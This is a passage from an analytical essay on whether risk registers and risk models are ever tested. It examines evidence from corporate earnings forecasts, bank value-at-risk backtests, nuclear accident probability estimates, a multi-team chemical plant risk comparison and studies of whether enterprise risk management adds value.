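The government has since changed its scenarios, including more general pandemic ones in its 2022 assessment. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), from the UK's public health agency, covers health risks over the next five years in more detail. According to Pulse Today's *Novel flu and coronavirus infections remain greatest health security threats*, the HSRA ranks new coronaviruses alongside flu among the greatest risks. Adding a coronavirus after a coronavirus pandemic is not evidence of better foresight. Companies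 seem to be giving pandemics less weight. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025*, from a professional body for business continuity, reports that pandemics had the highest impact rating in the national register but came only 15th when practitioners ranked incidents by likelihood for the coming year. Both ratings could be correct, since a pandemic is unlikely in any one year.

### Project registers and published risk factors

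Projects ought to be easier to study than countries because they end after a few months or years, so a firm can compare the first week's register with the problems that followed. A large firm may also finish dozens of projects a year. In 2010, Karel de Bakker, Albert Boonstra and Hans Wortmann reviewed about a decade of research in *Does Risk Management Contribute to IT Project Success?* They concluded that researchers knew a lot about why IT projects fail, but had very little evidence that project teams used this knowledge to manage their risks.

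That does not show whether the teams' lists were good. A team might list the right risks and ignore them, or deal with them so well that the list later looks alarmist. Researchers would need the original register and a record of what the team did about each entry to tell these cases apart.

Listing more risks may make a forecast worse. *Risk-Based Forecasting and Planning and Management Earnings Forecasts* (Ittner and Michels, 2016) cites experiments by Magne Jørgensen on estimating the work needed to develop software. He found that people who identified more risks could become more optimistic about the work and more confident in their estimates, possibly because writing down a danger makes people feel more in control of it. If managers respond the same way when they compile a risk register, a longer register might leave them with a less accurate forecast of the year's costs.

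Since 2005 the SEC has required listed companies in the United States to publish something like a risk register, a description of their main risk factors in their annual reports. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risk wrote more about their risks, and that the kinds of risk they emphasised matched the kinds they faced. Critics had expected lawyers to fill the section with standard warnings. Investors also appeared to use the information, because it was reflected in share prices.

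This is evidence that the disclosures are informative. But a heavily indebted company that writes at length about debt is describing its present situation, which takes less foresight than predicting which of its risks will cause a loss. The disclosures also give no probabilities, so a company that warns of a recall, a strike, a cyberattack and a supplier failure can claim to have anticipated any of them. It has a legal reason to include all four, since shareholders may sue over a danger it left out.

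### Evidence from earnings forecasts

Many listed companies publish an estimate of their earnings each year and later report the actual figure, so outsiders can check how accurate the estimate was. If good risk management helps managers predict what will happen, companies that do it well should publish more accurate estimates.

Ittner and Michels tested this with a survey in which Aon, an insurance broker, asks executives detailed questions about their firm's risk management. They studied 211 annual earnings forecasts from 85 listed US firms that had answered the survey between 2011 and 2014. They used 25 of the survey's questions to rate how thoroughly each firm identified the causes of its risks, measured them and used the results in budgets, investments and strategy. They then compared the ratings with the gap between forecast and actual earnings per share.

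On average the gap was 0.76% of the share price, or about 38 cents on a $50 share. A firm whose overall rating was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between firms, had a gap 16.1% smaller, or about 6 cents less on the same share. The result held after adjusting for firm size, share volatility and the errors of outside analysts. Adjusting for analysts' errors is especially useful because they indicate how hard a firm's earnings are to predict from public information.

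The 29% of firms that forecast with probability distributions or simulations had errors 0.20 percentage points lower, a difference of more than a quarter of the average error. Greater use of numbers to assess risks was associated with 12.9% lower errors. The score for identifying what drives risks and how they are connected had no clearly significant relationship with accuracy by itself, but it was associated with greater accuracy in firms that also measured their risks numerically. If these relationships are causal, estimating risks helps a company more than just listing them in a register.

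Better-rated firms also published narrower forecast ranges, unless they used probability distributions. Their actual earnings were not significantly more or less likely to fall within the range. This is a modest sign of skill, because a narrower range is easier to miss. It doesn't test calibration, because the companies didn't say how likely their earnings were to fall within the range.

The main weakness is that each firm answered the survey only once, so Ittner and Michels couldn't see whether a firm's forecasts improved when its risk management did. As a partial substitute, they looked at the same firms' forecasts from 2005 to 2007 and found no relationship with the later ratings. This suggests the better-rated firms hadn't been better forecasters all along. It supports the case for risk management only if these firms adopted the more advanced practices after the financial crisis, which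 the researchers assumed from general surveys rather than observed. A new finance director who improved both forecasting and risk management would produce the same pattern.

The firms also chose to take part, and two-thirds of the respondents were Aon's clients. The firms' forecasts were about as accurate as those of similar firms outside the survey, so the sample looks less unusual, but it is still small. Managers can also bring earnings closer to a forecast without any foresight, for instance by postponing spending when a shortfall looks likely.

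Li, Stack and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise Risk Management and Management Earnings Forecasts*, studied the adoption of enterprise risk management rather than its sophistication at one moment. They found that adoption made managers more likely to publish earnings forecasts and made the forecasts more accurate, especially longer-range ones. They attribute this partly to better use of information from inside and outside the firm, and partly to steadier earnings, which are easier to forecast accurately even if managers have learned nothing new.

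Their result supports Ittner and Michels's, using a different approach. The selection problem remains, because firms may adopt the practice just when they hire new managers or install better information systems.

Neither study tests whether the risks listed in a register occur. Earnings depend on hundreds of factors, most of them ordinary, such as prices, wages and sales. A company could forecast its earnings well for ten years without foreseeing that a flood at a magnet factory would stop its production in the eleventh.

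### Training the people who estimate

Hubbard recommends training managers to give calibrated probabilities. Independent experiments show that people can learn this skill, within limits. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each one. The participants improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others.

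Forecasts of real events are a closer match to a risk register. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Some participants received less than an hour of training in reasoning about probabilities, such as starting from how often similar events had happened before. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained participants. That is a good improvement for so little training, but a manager whose estimates are badly wrong will need a larger one.

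Forecasters in the tournaments also answered clear questions with deadlines, and they usually learned the outcomes within months. The bed maker's purchasing director might wait ten years to learn whether her estimate for the motor supplier was reasonable. She would get faster feedback by forecasting smaller events, such as late shipments or price rises, but skill at predicting late shipments may not extend to factory fires.

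No company or government is known to publish Brier scores or a calibration record for its own risk register. In the 2017 edition of its register, the Cabinet Office explained how some assessments had changed since 2015, but it included no chapter on how earlier ratings had turned out. Power's account of defensive record-keeping suggests that organisations might prefer not to publish such scores because a poor one would be evidence against whoever kept the register. Outsiders could use Britain's public editions to compare ratings with events, though they would first have to decide what "high probability" meant.

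## How models of failure have been tested in banking, nuclear power and chemical plants

Large banks keep a public record for one risk, that market prices will move against their traders. A bank forecasts its possible loss every working day and learns the result the next. Nuclear and chemical engineers also build explicit models of failure, but many of the accidents they model have never happened at the plant being modeled, so they have far less evidence to check the models against.

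### A forecast for every trading day

A bank's value at risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only a stated share of days. If its one-day value at risk is $50 million at 99% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. The figure doesn't show how much more it could lose on such a day.

Many banks calculate value at risk by historical simulation. The bank works out what the shares, bonds and contracts it holds today would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days. The fifth-largest loss is roughly its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on 1% of days. Anyone with the bank's trading results can check how often its losses exceed the forecast.

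The international rules for this check come from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), published by the Basle (now Basel) Committee, a group of bank supervisors from several countries. Every quarter, a bank looks at its last 250 trading days, about a year, and counts the days on which it lost more than its value at risk. The committee calls these days exceptions. An accurate model at the 99% level should produce 2.5 of them on average.

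A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and its supervisor normally does nothing. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone and generally has to hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong and raises the multiplier in the bank's capital calculation from three to four. A later version of the rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, keeps these boundaries but changes the multipliers.

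The committee worked out how often accurate and inaccurate models would produce each number of exceptions. Its figures give these chances of landing in each zone:

| Share of days on which losses really exceed value at risk | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the bank claims | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

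A bank whose losses exceed its forecast twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The committee found no single cut-off that would pass nearly all the good models and reject nearly all the bad ones, so it put a yellow zone between the green and red zones. Undetected errors can be large. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank whose losses exceed its value at risk on 3% of days would have to raise that figure by nearly 25% to reduce the rate to 1%.

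The test also covers only one-day forecasts, although the 1996 rules had banks calculate their capital from possible losses over ten days. The Basle Committee chose one-day forecasts because it thought that comparing ten-day forecasts with actual results would probably mean little, given how much traders buy and sell in that time. Supervisors therefore have to assume that a model that works for one day also works for ten.

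### What the backtests found in 2007 and 2008

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied the daily value-at-risk forecasts and trading results of five large US banks. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded value at risk, which was on average about twice what it needed to be. During the crisis, losses exceeded it on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. At the 10% rate, a bank would have 25 such days in 250 instead of the expected 2.5.

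The Swiss bank UBS had a similar experience. The trade-press report *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* counted 16 exceptions at UBS in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. UBS had 29 in all of 2007 and 50 in 2008. An accurate model would have produced about 22 exceptions in the nine quiet years before, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing none. So the model had overstated risk for years, but the committee's zones treat zero exceptions as green.

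The earlier caution arose partly because banks included fees and interest in their daily results, and this income hid some trading losses. Their forecasts then failed in the crisis largely because they relied on old prices. UBS used five years of history, so most of its sample came from calmer markets. O'Brien and Szerszen found that value at risk at the US banks took months to adjust to the larger daily swings in profits and losses.

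The exceptions also came in clusters, although the backtest treats each day as independent. Over the calm and crisis periods combined, only one bank's exception rate differed significantly from 1%. Anyone who checked only the total would have called the other banks' models accurate, even though nearly all the exceptions came during the crisis, when the banks most needed good forecasts.

With these records, the researchers could also test rival models. They built some from each bank's past trading results and designed them to raise the forecast quickly after volatile days. During the crisis, these models produced fewer exceptions than the banks' own, and the exceptions didn't cluster. But the models overreacted to single large losses and couldn't show a bank which of its holdings were dangerous.

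*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) reports that banks' forecasts became too cautious again after the crisis. A later trade-press analysis, *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, describes the period from late 2021 to early 2023 as the toughest these models had faced. About three dozen US banks together had between 10 and 30 exceptions a quarter, compared with no more than seven in each of the previous six quarters. But 36 accurate models would produce about 23 exceptions a quarter, so the industry's total was close to what it should have been, though individual banks may have done badly. The earlier quarters had too few exceptions.

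A backtest covers only the holdings that a bank includes in it. From January 2008, UBS left its US subprime mortgage exposures and some related securities out of its published value at risk, according to UBS's *Registration Document* (2009). The bank also responded sensibly to its model's failure by beginning to rely less on statistical models and more on stress tests, which estimate its losses in an imagined crisis. But UBS didn't publish the results of these tests, arguing that banks' methods differ too much for a fair comparison. Even with the results, outsiders couldn't have counted exceptions as they do in a backtest, because the scenarios had no probabilities assigned to them.

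### The loss that comes once in a thousand years

Banks also built models of operational risk, which includes fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. Under the Basel II rules, a bank could use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against these losses, if its supervisor approved. The model estimated an annual loss that the bank should exceed only once in a thousand years, and the bank held enough capital to cover it.

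The model at UBS had two parts. The bank used its records of operational losses since 2002 mainly to estimate the losses it expected in ordinary business. For extreme losses it relied mainly on scenarios, which experts reviewed at least once a year "to ensure their validity". This review was closer to validation in ISO's sense, in which managers sign something off, than to a check against outcomes. In 2008, UBS adjusted the scenarios to reflect recent events in the industry, including losses from unauthorised trading.

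Seven years of records, from 2002 to 2008, can't test an estimate of this kind. If a bank has estimated its one-in-a-thousand-year loss correctly, there is a 99.3% chance that no year in such a period will exceed it. If losses of that size came once in a hundred years, ten times as often as the bank thought, the chance would still be 93%. Pooling the records of 100 banks over ten years would give 1,000 bank-years, but accurate models would produce, on average, only one year of losses above the estimate. The banks' losses also aren't independent, since regulators may fine many of them for the same misconduct.

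The Basel Committee withdrew these internal models in its reforms of December 2017. It said that some banks had held too little capital for operational risk to cover their losses in the financial crisis, and that losses from misconduct and weak controls had shown how hard this risk was to model. It had earlier complained that the models were complex and varied too much for supervisors to compare banks. Banks now have to use a standard formula based on their income and, in many countries, their past losses. Supervisors can check whether a bank has applied the formula correctly, though it doesn't forecast the worst year in a thousand any better than the models did.

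### Two generators and one flood

Nuclear engineers can't wait for enough accidents to estimate their frequency, so they calculate the probability of an accident from the frequencies of smaller, more common failures. They use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and works back to its causes, distinguishing causes that are enough on their own from causes that must occur together.

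Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years and has two diesel generators to keep the cooling pumps running. A generator fails if its engine doesn't start, which happens 1.5% of the time, or if its fuel pump breaks, which happens 0.5% of the time. Either fault is enough, so the fault tree gives each generator a failure probability of about 2%. In the event tree, the core overheats only if the power goes out and both generators fail:

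0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004 a year, or once in 25,000 years

This calculation is correct only if the failure of one generator doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. Suppose both stand in the same basement, and one power cut in a hundred comes with a flood that disables both. The flood alone then causes an accident with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years, which is 25 times the rate in the first calculation. Putting a third generator in the basement would hardly help, because the flood would disable it too.

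Something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Waves of more than ten metres had struck the area before. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) write in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* that this became known in the 1980s, after the plant was built, and that both the operator and the Japanese safety regulator ignored it.

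Engineers can add a flood to the tree once they think of it, but it is much harder to add a regulator that doesn't enforce its rules. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, point out that models of plant safety assume perfect compliance, an assumption they call untrue.

### Core melts and reactor-years

The Reactor Safety Study, which US regulators published in 1975, was the first big study of this kind for commercial reactors. It estimated that a reactor would suffer core damage once in 20,000 years of operation, with an upper bound of about once in 3,300 years.

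When Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared such estimates with the historical record, the world's reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years and had ten core meltdowns, counting the three at Fukushima as one. That is one meltdown per 1,450 reactor-years, about 14 times the rate in the 1975 study's main estimate. If the true rate had been at the study's upper bound, the chance of ten or more meltdowns would still have been only about 1.4%.

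A defender of the study can reply that this comparison mixes very different reactors. The study analysed the two main American designs, pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors. Only three of the ten accidents, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Greifswald in East Germany and Fukushima, involved commercial reactors of these types. The others included an experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium, several gas-cooled reactors and the Soviet design at Chernobyl.

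If the two American types accounted for three-quarters of the world's operating experience, their record would be three accidents in about 10,900 reactor-years, or one in 3,600. That is still more than five times the study's main estimate, but it is just within the upper bound, so the reply has some force. It can be taken too far, though, because after any accident someone can find a feature that sets that reactor apart, and a narrow enough category will contain no accidents. Analysts need to choose the category beforehand, just as a company needs to define the entries in its risk register before a loss.

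Reactors have probably become safer too. Five of the ten accidents happened before 1970, when there were few reactors, and by 2008 an industry estimate for US plants had fallen to one core melt per 50,000 reactor-years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque calculated the risk before and after Fukushima using several statistical methods, some of which allow for improving safety.

| Assumption about the accident rate | Reactor-years per core melt, before Fukushima | Reactor-years per core melt, after Fukushima |
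|---|---|---|
| It has always been the same | 1,620 | 1,500 |
| It changes steadily over time | 103,000 | 31,000 |
| It varies, and recent years are the best guide | 22,600 | 510 |

With so few nuclear accidents, the estimated risk depends more on the analyst's method than on the record. Fukushima raises the estimate by 8% under the first assumption, roughly triples it under the second and multiplies it by 44 under the third. The researchers prefer the third because a statistical test rejected the idea that accidents in different years are independent. The published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), reaches a similar conclusion using three definitions of an accident. But in a world with 433 reactors, one core melt in 510 reactor-years means almost one a year, which is hard to believe after only ten in half a century.

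Analysts can get more data by counting less serious events. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) uses past frequencies to estimate the chance of an accident somewhere in the world during five randomly chosen years. It estimates a 14% chance of an accident at level 7, the top of the international scale, and a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) analyses 216 accidents and incidents. Counting more events makes the estimated frequency more precise, but the estimate is then for events milder than a meltdown.

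Engineers use precursors to connect the two. A precursor is an event that would have damaged the core if the remaining safeguards had also failed, such as a power cut in which one of the two generators didn't start. An analyst uses the event tree to estimate how likely each precursor was to end in core damage, then adds up these probabilities. If 1,000 reactor-years contain ten precursors with a 1% chance each, the total is 0.1 core melts, or one in 10,000 reactor-years. The estimate improves with experience even if no core ever melts. But the 1% comes from the same model the engineers want to check. If they have left the flood out of the tree, they will also underestimate how close each precursor came to core damage.

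### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

A chemical company that commissions a risk analysis usually gets one set of numbers, so it can't see how much those numbers depend on who did the work. The European Union paid for a comparison called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven experienced teams from different countries, including consultants, government bodies and a university, analysed the same ammonia storage plant (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*).

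The plant received ammonia by ship, road tanker and pipeline. It stored up to 15,000 tonnes in one refrigerated tank and another 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised ones. The teams had the same documents, could join one site visit, and shared the answers to their questions. All seven identified the most important dangers. Six then estimated how often an agreed set of accidents would happen.

| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
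|---|---|---|---|
| Arm connecting a road tanker breaks or comes loose | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 270 years | 25,000 |
| Ten-inch pipe ruptures | Once in 50 million years | Once in 2,500 years | 20,000 |
| Arm connecting a ship breaks or comes loose | Once in 240,000 years | Once in 170 years | 1,400 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 100 million years | Once in 1 million years | 100 |
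| Four-inch pipe breaks | Once in 17,000 years | Once in 1,400 years | 12 |

Much of the disagreement arose because the teams interpreted the question differently. One team analysed ten metres of the pipeline that supplied the plant, and another analysed a kilometre. One team assumed that the ten-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was in use all year. That difference alone can change the result by a factor of more than 400. The teams also chose failure rates from different databases, and some took different numbers from the same one.

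Teams are also likely to underestimate how uncertain their estimates are. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team gave a margin of error around its estimate, but these margins were much narrower than the spread of estimates across teams.

The teams agreed more closely on how the risks ranked. Four of the six thought the ship's connecting arm was the most likely to fail, and all six ranked a road tanker bursting among the least likely accidents. The two teams that didn't rank the ship's arm first had relied entirely on general industry data and ignored the plant's own safety measures.

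The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide for each accident to happen, rather than estimating frequencies, and treated accidents that needed more failures as less likely. Its ranking was almost the reverse of the others', with the ship's arm among the least likely accidents and the bursting road tanker among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that the number of barriers means little without a judgment of how good each one is. The same objection applies to companies that lower a risk's score whenever they add another control to the register.

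A ranking may be enough for a plant manager deciding what to fix first. But a planner who wants to keep houses out of any area where the yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 needs the actual risk figures, and the teams put this boundary at very different distances from the plant.

Like the comparison of the two hospital groups, the exercise measured reliability, not accuracy. Teams that used the same database could have agreed on a wrong figure. In a 2017 review, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers observed that many industries use quantitative risk analysis, but that far less research has examined whether it is valid.

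### What a clean record can show

A company that has never had a serious accident may take this as evidence that its estimates are right. How much evidence it is depends on the length of the record. If the probability of an accident is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the largest p that still leaves at least a 5% chance of such a record:

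(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 years without a failure, this gives 13.9%. The company can be 95% confident that its annual risk is below that limit, but it can't rule out a risk of one in eight. The true risk may be much smaller, though the company can't tell that from the record. For long records, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of years, so the company would need about 300 years without a failure to lower it to 1% and about 3,000 years to lower it to 0.1%.

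The same calculation applies to new reactors. According to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, an article from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, the French company Areva estimated that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years. Confirming this from experience alone would take about 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or about 11,000 years if all 433 of the reactors in Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's calculation were EPRs. Areva's estimate may be right, but the evidence for it has to come from the model and from tests of the reactor's parts.

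### Which risks a company could test

Value at risk can be tested because banks make hundreds of forecasts a year and anyone can learn the results. It failed in 2007 because markets changed faster than the banks' data did. Reactor accidents are rare, but operators around the world can combine their records if their reactors are similar enough. A model of failure is therefore easiest to test when the events are frequent, the system stays much the same and organisations share their data. These conditions can partly substitute for one another.

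UBS used this principle for loans. It sorted borrowers into 15 classes, each with its own range of default probabilities, and regularly checked how well its rating methods predicted defaults. It developed the ratings mainly from statistics where it had records of enough defaults, and relied more on its credit officers' judgment where it had few. Most risk registers use the same kind of score for risks estimated mainly from statistics and those estimated more from judgment, without marking the difference.

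Seven risks from the hospital-bed maker's register show how few entries would meet all the conditions.

| Risk | Frequent at this company? | Stable? | Shared data? | What the company could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | Yes | Mostly | Not needed | Its own forecasts, within a year |
| Minor injuries at work | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Its own forecasts, and its rate against the industry's |
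| Changes in the euro | Yes | Not in a crisis | Yes | Daily forecasts, as banks do |
| Factory fire | No | Mostly | Yes, through insurers | The industry's rate, but hardly its own |
| Bankruptcy of the motor supplier | No | Partly | Yes, through credit ratings | The ratings, but not this one supplier |
| Major cyberattack | No | No, because attackers adapt | Partly | Very little |
| Failure of a new type of bed | No | No | Hardly any | Very little |

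Only the first two meet all the conditions or come close. The next three are partly testable, mostly with other people's data, and the last two are barely testable. These examples are not a survey, but the risks that reach a board are probably harder to test than these. The largest risks tend to be rare or new, while managers handle late deliveries and minor injuries without involving the board.

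The company can still test parts of a model when it can't test the whole. The bed maker's 0.6% annual chance of halted production depends partly on how often the supplier's factory stops and how often a stoppage outlasts the stock of motors. The company could check both figures against insurers' records of stoppages at similar factories. It could also place a large order with the second supplier at short notice, which would give some indication of whether that supplier can fill the gap. The company wouldn't learn from these tests that both suppliers buy their magnets from the same factory, but the purchasing director could find that out by asking them.

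## Whether adopting enterprise risk management improves results

The bed maker's board could ask whether companies that adopt enterprise risk management do better than companies that don't, rather than how accurate its forecasts are. Most researchers who have studied this compare the two groups' share prices or accounts. A few have studied US banks that a 2010 law forced to adopt part of the practice, which reduces the selection problem.

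### What investors pay for adopters

Many of these studies measure a company's value by Tobin's Q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with what its assets would cost to replace. Replacement costs are hard to find, so researchers usually rely on the accounts:

Tobin's Q = (market value of shares + book value of liabilities) / book value of assets

Suppose the bed maker's accounts show assets of $500 million and liabilities of $200 million, and its shares are worth $350 million. Its Q is (350 + 200) / 500, or 1.1. If investors came to expect fewer expensive accidents at the company, they would bid up the shares, and Q would rise before any benefit appeared in the accounts. This makes Q better than last year's profit for judging a programme that may take years to produce results.

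In *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011) estimated that US insurers that practised enterprise risk management were worth roughly 20% more by this measure than those that didn't. They studied a single industry so that differences in regulation and markets wouldn't distort the comparison. According to Merriman's synopsis of the paper, the sample covered 117 listed insurers and 687 firm-years (a firm-year is one insurer in one year). Insurers don't have to report whether they practise enterprise risk management, so Hoyt and Liebenberg searched public documents for phrases such as "holistic risk management" and "chief risk officer", and dated the earliest evidence for each company. They classed only 8.5% of the firm-years, about 58, as years in which the insurer practised it.

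Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to correct for the selection problem by estimating two equations together. One predicts which insurers adopt the practice, using characteristics such as size and the share of stock that institutions own. The other predicts Q from adoption and other influences on value, such as profit and debt. The model also allows for unmeasured influences. If insurers that are more likely to adopt the practice than the first equation predicts are also more valuable than the second predicts, the model attributes part of their value to those influences.

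This correction turned a simple gap of about 4% into a premium of about 20%. It would have made the estimate smaller if successful insurers were simply more likely to adopt the practice. Both figures can be right only if, without the practice, the adopters would have been worth about 13% less than the other insurers. That is possible, since troubled companies sometimes appoint a chief risk officer, but the adopters don't look troubled. In an earlier version of the study with the same title (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2008), adopters earned an average of 2.4% on their assets, compared with 1.0% for the others. Almost all of the adopters paid a dividend, compared with fewer than two-thirds of the others.

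The premium also looks implausibly large when converted into share value. The 2008 version put it at 16.7%. The average adopter in that version had assets of $93.5 billion, liabilities of $83.4 billion and shares worth $19.8 billion. The liabilities are the same with or without enterprise risk management, so the whole premium has to come from the shares, which would have been worth only about $5 billion without the premium. The estimate implies that enterprise risk management nearly quadrupled the value of the average adopter's shares. For an insurer with a Q of 1.1 and liabilities equal to two-thirds of its assets, the implied gain in share value is smaller but still more than 50%.

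One likely reason is the way the model separates the effect of the practice from everything else. The model works best with a variable that influences adoption but has no other effect on value. In the 2008 version, institutional ownership appears in the equation for adoption but not in the one for value. Yet its correlation with Q was 0.22, higher than the 0.16 for adoption. If pension funds and other institutions prefer well-run insurers, the estimated effect of enterprise risk management may include value that comes from good management in general. A similar model applied to another group of insurers produced a premium of 54.3%, which suggests that the method can yield very large estimates. The adopters in Hoyt and Liebenberg's samples were somewhat more valuable than the other insurers, but the evidence that the practice caused the difference is weak.

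### What the other studies found

Researchers have also tried other samples and measures of success. Gatzert and Martin (2015), in *Determinants and Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, reviewed eight studies, counting the two versions of Hoyt and Liebenberg's separately. One of the eight was an early version of Grace, Leverty and colleagues' *The Value of Investing in Enterprise Risk Management* (2015), which used a detailed survey of insurers to find out which parts of enterprise risk management help. Later, Bohnert, Gatzert and colleagues (2018) studied European insurers, and Gao, Hsu and Liu (2025) studied companies outside finance in *Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations*. The table's details of the studies by Beasley, Gordon, Pagach, McShane, Tahir, Grace and their co-authors come from Gatzert and Martin.

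| Study | Sample | Sign of adoption | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beasley, Pagach and Warr (2008) | 120 US companies, 1992–2003 | Hiring of a chief risk officer | Share price after the announcement | No general reaction |
| Gordon, Loeb and Tseng (2009) | 112 US companies, 2005 | Key words, then an index based on COSO's four objectives | Share returns above those expected for the company's market risk | Higher where the programme suited the company |
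| Pagach and Warr (2010) | 106 US companies, 1992–2004 | Chief risk officer | Several financial measures | Less volatile share price, little else |
| Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011) | 117 US insurers, 1998–2005 | Words in public documents | Tobin's Q | Roughly 20% higher |
| McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2011) | 82 US insurers | Standard & Poor's rating | Tobin's Q | Higher up to the middle rating, then flat |
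| Tahir and Razali (2011) | 528 Malaysian companies, 2007 | Company database | Tobin's Q | Higher, but not significantly |
| Grace and colleagues | 523 US insurers, 2004–2006 | Survey | Efficiency in costs and revenue | Higher with some practices |
| Bohnert and colleagues | European insurers | Standard & Poor's rating | Tobin's Q | Higher with high-quality risk management |
| Gao and colleagues | US-listed companies outside finance, 2004–2014 | Score from 0 to 3, based on filings | Quality of accounts, and volatility over the next three years | Signs of long-term benefits |

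Gatzert and Martin conclude that enterprise risk management generally has a positive effect on value and performance, but their table shows a clear positive result for only four of the eight studies. Two of those four are versions of Hoyt and Liebenberg's study. In the other four, the effect is positive only for some companies or some outcomes, or is positive but not statistically significant.

The result from Gordon, Loeb and Tseng may also be partly circular. They took the 53 companies with the best share returns and worked out how those companies' risk management varied with their size, complexity and other circumstances. They treated this pattern as best practice, then tested whether companies closer to it had higher returns, using a sample of 112 that included the same 53. A pattern fitted to those 53 companies will tend to describe them better than the other 59, even if risk management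 has no effect on returns.

Beasley, Pagach and Warr avoided some of the selection problem by looking at how share prices changed when companies announced that they had hired a senior risk executive. Lasting differences between companies matter less over such a short period. They found no significant reaction overall. Among companies outside finance, investors reacted more favourably if the company was large or had volatile earnings, and less favourably if it had a lot of cash or debt. The finance argument fits the result for cash, because a company with plenty of money can absorb a bad year, but not the result for debt. Investors may have taken the appointment as a sign that a heavily indebted company was in more danger than they had thought.

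McShane, Nair and Rustambekov came closest to testing whether managing risks together adds value beyond managing each one well separately. They used Standard & Poor's ratings, which sorted insurers' risk management into five categories from weak to excellent. Tobin's Q, a measure of firm value, rose with the rating over the lowest three categories, which the researchers interpreted as increasingly good traditional risk management. It didn't rise further in the top two, where insurers managed their risks together. With only 82 insurers, however, the researchers could easily have missed a modest gain at the top, and Bohnert and colleagues did find higher values among the better-rated European insurers.

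Grace and colleagues' survey let them examine particular tools. Gatzert and Martin report that life insurers benefited from economic capital models, which estimate how much capital a company needs to survive very bad years. This fits the finding that companies which quantify their risks publish more accurate earnings forecasts. A programme's benefits also have to cover its costs. Farrell and Gallagher (2015), in *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity*, point out that a programme uses money and opportunities that the company could have used elsewhere. Tobin's Q has an advantage over earnings stability as a measure of benefit, because investors should subtract these costs when they price the shares, while steadier earnings might have cost more than they were worth.

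Gao, Hsu and Liu's data show why selection remains a problem outside insurance. Companies had higher adoption scores if they had fewer weaknesses in their accounting controls, had not had to correct their published accounts, and had more financial experts on their audit committees. Such companies might produce better accounts and steadier results even without enterprise risk management. Gao, Hsu and Liu also compared adopters with similar non-adopters and found support for their main results, but they could match companies only on characteristics they had measured. Their sample was also unusually profitable, earning an average of 15% on assets, while companies with continuous records over the same years lost an average of 9%.

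*From Risk to Value*, a review of 79 studies published between 2000 and 2024, concludes that the benefit is well supported in both developed and developing economies. It also finds that results still differ, particularly in developing economies, the subject of most new research since 2016. More studies can reduce the role of chance, but they can't remove a bias that most of them share. Companies choose whether to adopt the practice, so 79 comparisons of adopters with non-adopters could all be wrong in the same direction.

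### How researchers decide who has adopted

These results also depend on whether researchers correctly identified which companies had adopted enterprise risk management. Many took the presence of a chief risk officer as a sign of adoption, but a new officer may be replacing an old one, or the company may only have changed someone's title. Researchers also often don't know when adoption began. In the 2008 version of their study, Hoyt and Liebenberg identified 24 adopters, 15 of them through a chief risk officer, and only eight of those through an announcement of the appointment. They didn't know when the 16 adopters without an announcement had started, so they couldn't compare the same insurers before and after adoption.

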